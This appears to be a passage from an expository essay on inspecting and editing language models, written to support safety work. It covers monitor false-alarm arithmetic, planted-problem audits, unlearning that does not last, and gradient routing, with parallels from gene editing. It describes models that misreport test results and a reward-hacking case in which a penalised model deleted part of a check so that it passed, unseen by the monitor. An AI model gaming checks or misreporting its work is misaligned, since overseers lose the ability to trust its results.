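Developers who want others to rely on an inspection of a model's internals should first state which kind of claim they are making. For a mechanism claim, they should report which components they counted, what share of the behavior these account for, and whether they tested sufficiency or necessity. If they used a sparse autoencoder, they should also report whether the behavior persists when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the real activations.

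The most important figures for a detection claim are the share of the behavior that the monitor catches and its false-alarm rate, both measured on kinds of data that its developers didn't use to build it. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when the behavior is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million replies, it will catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. Such a monitor may still be useful for choosing which replies to examine more closely, but not for blocking replies automatically.

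An absence claim needs an estimate of how often the inspection would have found the problem if it existed. Developers can measure this by planting problems in copies of the model and asking inspectors who don't know what was planted to look for them. Let $s$ be the share of planted problems that inspectors find, and $p$ the probability, before the inspection, that the model has such a problem. If inspectors never report a problem that isn't there, the probability after a clean inspection is

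$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + (1-p)}$$

In the reward-model audit, $s$ was at most about 0.15. If the probability of a problem was 50% before the audit, a single clean result would lower it only to about 46%. Ten independent audits would have about an 80% chance of finding the problem if there was one, and ten clean results would lower the probability to about 16%. But audits that use the same tools miss the same things, so ten clean results from them would lower it by less.

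The planted problems also have to resemble the ones that developers fear. Behaviors that researchers train in deliberately are probably unusually compact, so inspectors who find 19 of 20 planted problems might find a much smaller share of those that arose gradually during long and varied training. Developers should therefore also plant some problems in ways likely to spread them out, such as mixing a small number of bad examples into a long training run, and report the results for these separately.

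A defensible claim might then read as follows, with invented numbers. On five kinds of programming task not used to build it, the monitor flagged 92% of the replies in which the model misreported its test results, and 0.1% of the others. Inspectors found 17 of 20 planted tendencies to misreport results when the tendencies were compact, and 6 of 20 when they were spread out. They found no such tendency in the model itself. They tested only English conversations of fewer than 50,000 tokens.

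With these figures, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the model had such a tendency would lower that to about 13% for a compact tendency, but only to about 41% for a spread-out one. The claim would also apply only to the version of the model inspectors examined. Developers would have to repeat the inspection after each round of training, because training can bring a behavior back through other features, as in the BLOCK-EM experiments.

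## Changing one behavior without harming others

If inspectors find that a model tends to misreport its test results, its developers will want to remove that tendency without harming the model's other abilities. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count this kind of editing among the field's main goals. They also point out that a network's neurons, heads and layers don't each have a single job, so changing any of them is likely to affect several behaviors.

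### What an edit has to achieve

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) lists requirements for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. The model should stop giving the unwanted output, even when someone rephrases the prompt. Its other outputs should stay the same, and the procedure should take less computation than retraining from scratch. The edit should also last when developers or users train the model further, as they often do.

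Two fractions cover removal and durability. Let $b_0$ be the rate of the behavior before the edit, $b_1$ the rate just after it, $b_2$ the rate after further training, and $b_{\min}$ the lowest rate we could expect:

$$\text{removed} = \frac{b_0 - b_1}{b_0 - b_{\min}}, \qquad \text{kept} = \frac{b_0 - b_2}{b_0 - b_1}$$

If a model misreports its test results in 20% of replies before the edit, 2% after it and 11% after further training, the edit removed 90% of the behavior, but only half of that reduction lasted. Developers should measure all three rates on prompts they didn't use to make the edit.

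For side effects, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use a "neighborhood score". Suppose researchers edit a model so that it places Paris in Italy. They then check that it hasn't moved Marseille there too. If $p$ is the probability of "Italy" for Marseille before the edit and $p^*$ the probability after it, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|p^* - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

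A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the largest possible change. Testing closely related abilities is stricter than using a general exam, because the exam's average can hide serious damage to a few of them.

### Three kinds of genetic intervention

Sickle cell disease comes from a mutation in *HBB*, a gene for adult hemoglobin. The gene-editing treatment exa-cel (sold as Casgevy) leaves that mutation alone. *CRISPR Technology* explains that the treatment targets *BCL11A*, a gene whose product represses fetal hemoglobin. Technicians take blood stem cells from the patient and disrupt a stretch of DNA that boosts *BCL11A* in developing red blood cells. After doctors return the edited cells, the patient again makes fetal hemoglobin, which the *HBB* mutation doesn't affect.

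US regulators approved the treatment in December 2023. *Emerging Therapies for Sickle Cell Disease* reports that 29 of 30 patients with enough follow-up had no severe pain crises for at least a year. *Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies* describes a later analysis of 46 patients, in which fetal hemoglobin rose to more than 40% of total hemoglobin. The side effects were those doctors expect from the chemotherapy and transplant that the procedure requires. The trials excluded patients with advanced organ damage, so we know less about how well the treatment works for them.

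The edit spares other tissues partly because the DNA it disrupts functions specifically in red blood cells. The fault that causes the disease is elsewhere in the genome. Doctors found a better target by understanding how the body switches from fetal to adult hemoglobin than they would have by looking only for the cause of the disease.

The second case is *HMGCR*, the gene for an enzyme that the body needs to make cholesterol. Common variants near it have small effects on LDL cholesterol, but statins, which block the enzyme, lower LDL enough that they have substantially reduced heart disease worldwide. *Progress and promise in understanding the genetic basis of common diseases* uses this example to show that a gene with a small effect in a genome-wide study can still be a good drug target. A drug can change the enzyme's activity far more than a common variant does. If a variant lowers the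 activity by 3% and a drug lowers it by 60%, the drug has 20 times the effect on LDL, even if LDL responds in exact proportion.

The common variants are so weak partly because natural selection tends to keep strong ones rare. The common *BCL11A* variant also has a much smaller effect on fetal hemoglobin than the edit does. But larger interventions can have larger side effects. *HMGCR gene polymorphism is associated with residual cholesterol risk* cites studies that link a common *HMGCR* variant to type 2 diabetes and blood clotting as well as to LDL.

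The third intervention doesn't exist yet. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated what might happen if doctors could edit up to ten variants in an embryo. They predict that the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes would fall from 10% to 0.2%. For Alzheimer's disease, they predict that editing one variant would lower the risk from 5% to 2.9%, and editing ten to under 0.6%. They predict a smaller drop for depression, from 15% to 9%.

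Ten edits can change a trait with thousands of causes so much because the variance a variant explains is a poor guide to the effect of editing it. Let $p$ be the frequency of the harmful version of a variant and $\beta$ the effect of each copy. The variance explained is $2p(1-p)\beta^2$, as before, but replacing every harmful copy would change the trait by an average of $2p\beta$.

If 99% of copies in a population are harmful and each raises the trait by half a standard deviation, the variant explains only 0.5% of the variance, because nearly everyone carries the harmful version. Replacing both of a person's harmful copies would still lower the trait by about one standard deviation.

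Visscher and colleagues give several reasons to expect gene editing to achieve less than they predict. Few causal variants are known with certainty, and for coronary artery disease, being wrong about the top two variants would cut the predicted reduction in risk from about 32-fold to less than 10-fold. Editing tools can also damage DNA elsewhere. Pleiotropy is probably the hardest problem. Some variants protect against one disease but raise the risk of another, and a variant may have different roles at different stages of development. Five edits are predicted to lower LDL cholesterol by five standard deviations, far outside the range where geneticists have measured the effects.

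These cases show that an intervention can have a large effect even where natural variation has a small one. This isn't always so, and most of the thousands of variants that affect height are probably of little use to a doctor. In language models, researchers can test a component's potential effect directly by pushing it well beyond its normal range. For Vetter and colleagues' misalignment features, how much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it could change behavior.

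### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact tells researchers where to change it. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it knew. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%.
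2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Restore the original MLP outputs at a few neighboring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

They then edited one layer's MLP at a time to make the model give a false answer, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer this method normally edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts located there by tracing.

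The edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, so this test had little chance of finding a relationship. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

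Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to store it. An edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This makes sense if later layers read only the total in the residual stream. It also resembles the finding that nearly disjoint sets of weight rows can each install refusal.

Later studies of unlearning suggest the same. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes work challenging the assumption that removing knowledge requires changing specific regions of a model. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as one factor in choosing an intervention. Other researchers still try to locate knowledge first. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, which fine-tunes only the components where a model looks up a fact.

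All these studies share the weakness that nobody knows where the knowledge really is. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. From a pool containing most of the model's weights, they assigned each group its own random 5% and let the group's data change only those weights. Then they applied three existing unlearning methods and checked which weights changed.

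None of the methods found the right weights. The researchers scored each method by the probability that a weight from the correct set had changed more distinctively than one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515, although it was very good at stopping the model from revealing the addresses. A simple method that was given the correct weights scored 0.915. It made the model forget the addresses about as thoroughly, did less damage to other abilities, and left the model revealing the fewest addresses after further training. But for phone numbers and driver's licenses, the best existing method held up just as well after further training.

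So knowing which weights store a piece of knowledge can be useful, at least when researchers have the right ones. Current methods may fail to benefit because they can't identify those weights. However, the experiment is unusually favorable to precise edits, because the training forced the details into a small set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store knowledge so locally.

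### When removed knowledge comes back

Further training can often undo unlearning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of how well methods for unlearning hazardous biology withstand it. The paper tests nine methods that change a model's existing weights against its own method, REX, which moves the knowledge into parts that can be deleted. The experiments used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

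REX first copies the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does, and adds the copies to the model. During training, hazardous text changes only the copies, and ordinary text changes only the original experts. REX then deletes the copies and applies a mild form of standard unlearning to the remaining model.

The table shows their results for the model Qwen3.5. The hazardous-knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing gives 25%. The further training used general instructions with the life-science parts removed.

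| Method | Hazardous knowledge after removal | After further training | Share removed | Share kept | General knowledge after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% | – | – | 82.2% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% | 87% | 80% | 78.7% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 67% | 13% | 82.0% |
| PDU | 47.8% | 81.8% | 61% | 4% | 81.4% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 76.0% | 12% | 106% | 78.3% |

RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, at first seemed to remove two-thirds of the hazardous knowledge with almost no loss of general knowledge, but nearly all of what it removed returned after further training. NPO removed very little, but none of it returned. REX removed the most, and most of it stayed removed, but general knowledge fell by about 3.5 percentage points. For biology, most of the initial loss of general knowledge was in related subjects such as medicine.

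The comparison favors REX because the researchers put the deleted experts back before the further training and removed them again afterward, so they could absorb whatever the model relearned. The other methods had no equivalent step. The result shows that a developer can continue training without most of the knowledge returning, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone else trained the public version after the experts were removed.

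REX also moved the knowledge less completely than the table suggests. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the hazardous-knowledge score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the ordinary unlearning then lowered it to 29.6%. Further training then raised it to 55.0%. But deleting the same number of random experts barely changed the score, so REX had moved part of the knowledge into the new experts.

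Removed knowledge may return so easily because unlearning leaves most of it in place and suppresses it. Adults similarly still have intact genes for fetal hemoglobin, and exa-cel works by weakening the repressor that keeps those genes switched off. Further training of a model would likewise only have to undo the suppression, a much smaller change than learning the subject again.

### Making a behavior removable during training

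Developers can avoid searching for a behavior by deciding in advance where the model will learn it. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Ordinary training lets every example change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask that depends on the example $z$:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i(z)\, \frac{\partial E(z)}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $E$ is the training error, $\eta$ the step size, and $m_i(z)$ usually 1 or 0. If $m_i(z)$ is 0, the example can't change weight $i$.

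Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking and used it to keep biology separate in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia:

1. Set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.
2. On articles labeled as biology, run the whole model but change only the set-aside weights.
3. On some of the other articles, switch the set-aside weights off, so that the model learns to work without them.
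4. On everything else, train normally.
5. When training ends, set the set-aside weights to zero.

The resulting model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because other articles also contain some biology. The researchers needed 350 steps of further training to bring its biology back to the level of an ordinary model. They needed the same number for a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects, but only 50 for one treated with RMU. Learning everything else took about 5–6% more compute than usual.

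The method still works when many labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the final model was only about as good at Spanish as if it had been trained on 0.7% of that unlabeled text. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption, in which further Spanish text mostly changes the set-aside weights once those weights specialize in Spanish, even without a mask. Absorption was stronger in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

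In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, with a separate removable module for each. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, removing a module had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject. One training run could therefore replace five, although each module added some parameters. When they labeled only half the data, the model with removable modules learned much less of the unwanted subjects than one trained on filtered data.

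These methods have limits that better masks may not fix. Roland and colleagues note that if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Shilov and colleagues point out that a model that no longer knows a subject can still use information about it in the prompt.

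### Routing a behavior instead of a subject

Knowledge of biology is easier to label than dishonesty. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They assumed developers have a monitor that catches only some kinds of cheating.

The obvious use of such a monitor is to lower the reward whenever it detects cheating. Ward and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model that had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return code for checking the answers. The monitor could detect only one cheat, replacing the check with one that always passes. The penalty eliminated that cheat, but the model learned to delete part of the check instead. It did so in about 26% of its attempts, and a developer who relied on the monitor would not have noticed.

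Their alternative, GRAFT, doesn't change the reward. It adds two groups of neurons to each MLP and trains only these. Training changes only the second group when the monitor detects cheating, and both groups otherwise. The researchers also train the model with the second group switched off, on separate tasks where cheating isn't possible, and delete that group at the end. With both groups in place, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Without the second group, it almost never cheated, and its success rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

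Cheats that the monitor couldn't detect never became common in this experiment, probably because the detectable one already earned full reward and others couldn't earn more. In some smaller experiments, the model did use undetectable cheats throughout training, and deleting the second group still reduced them. The two kinds of cheating must therefore have shared some of their mechanism. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that when they don't, deleting the group can leave the undetectable kind in place.

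They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of programming work, half of which contained cheating, and labeled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When they told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. A model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of those tasks. However, this was a single training run, and most methods differed little when the models weren't told to cheat.

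Models trained with GRAFT were often somewhat less capable than models trained with a penalty, because some useful skills ended up in the neurons the researchers deleted. GRAFT can also fail if the model learns only to cheat, since training then has no honest attempts to reward.

Geneticists have nothing like this. The equivalent would be a breeder arranging for every variant that raises the risk of a disease to end up on one spare chromosome, then discarding that chromosome. Developers can choose to concentrate a behavior that would otherwise spread through the network. But they need to know about the behavior before or during training and be able to recognize at least some examples, so they can't route a kind of deception that nobody has noticed.

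### How many small changes can limit side effects

A spread-out behavior has one advantage for editors. Suppose that changing component $i$ by a small amount $x_i$ changes deception by $a_i x_i$ and some useful behavior by $b_i x_i$. To lower deception by $\Delta$ and leave the useful behavior alone, we need

$$\sum_i a_i x_i = -\Delta, \qquad \sum_i b_i x_i = 0$$

If a single component controls two behaviors, we can't change one behavior without affecting the other. When many components are involved, we can usually choose a combination of changes whose side effects cancel. Mitchell and Cheney explain selective breeding in a similar way.

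The cost depends on how similar the two sets of effects are. If $c$ is the cosine between the lists $a$ and $b$, protecting the useful behavior makes the smallest possible edit larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

This is 1.25 when $c$ is 0.6 but about 7 when $c$ is 0.99. Larger edits are riskier because the effects add up reliably only when the changes are small.

Results from AlphaEdit, one of the methods that Boglioni and colleagues tested, are consistent with this. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should not affect other facts, but when the facts to forget and the facts to keep were very similar, stronger edits damaged both almost equally.

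Each behavior we want to protect adds another equation, and the calculation doesn't protect behaviors we forget to list. Network pleiotropy makes this a serious problem, so developers need a wide range of tests for side effects, including some they didn't use when designing the edit.

### Weights, directions and data

Developers can change a trained model's behavior by editing chosen weights, steering the model along a direction that many components share, or retraining it on new data.

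| Method | Works best when | Main weakness for a spread-out behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Editing chosen weights | A few components account for most of the behavior | Other components can still produce it |
| Steering a shared direction | Many components affect the behavior through one direction | Also changes everything else that depends on the direction |
| Retraining on data | Developers have varied examples of good and bad behavior | Can teach the model to hide the behavior, and may not last |
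| Routing during training | Developers know about the behavior in advance | Comes too late for behavior the model has already learned |

Editing chosen weights is the least suitable method for changing a behavior that is spread across many components. In the earlier example of a model with 1,000 equal contributions, removing ten of them would reduce the behavior by only 1%. An edit can still succeed by adding a strong push in the opposite direction, as when Eswar and colleagues installed refusal by deleting rows of weights. But those edits also made the model worse at math and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

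Steering suits behaviors that have many sources but one readout, as refusal seems to in several models. But the steering direction may control more than the developers want. The directions that Joad and colleagues studied changed refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Ward and colleagues also tested a method that steers the model toward cheating during training and stops afterward, which is meant to reduce how much the model itself learns to cheat. The method reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT.

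Retraining can change a behavior that has no single readout, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together without anyone having to find the important ones. It is the closest thing developers have to polygenic editing. But it improves only what the training data and the grader capture, so training against an imperfect monitor can produce a model that cheats in ways the monitor misses. Training can also restore a behavior through other features, as in the BLOCK-EM experiments.

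The developers of the model that misreports its test results should therefore first find out whether one direction controls most of the misreporting. If it does, they could steer the model along that direction as a temporary measure while they collect varied examples for retraining. If it doesn't, retraining right away is probably better, as long as they keep some kinds of misreporting out of the training data and test on those. For the next model, they could use gradient routing with the examples they have collected. A monitor would still be useful even if it missed some cases.
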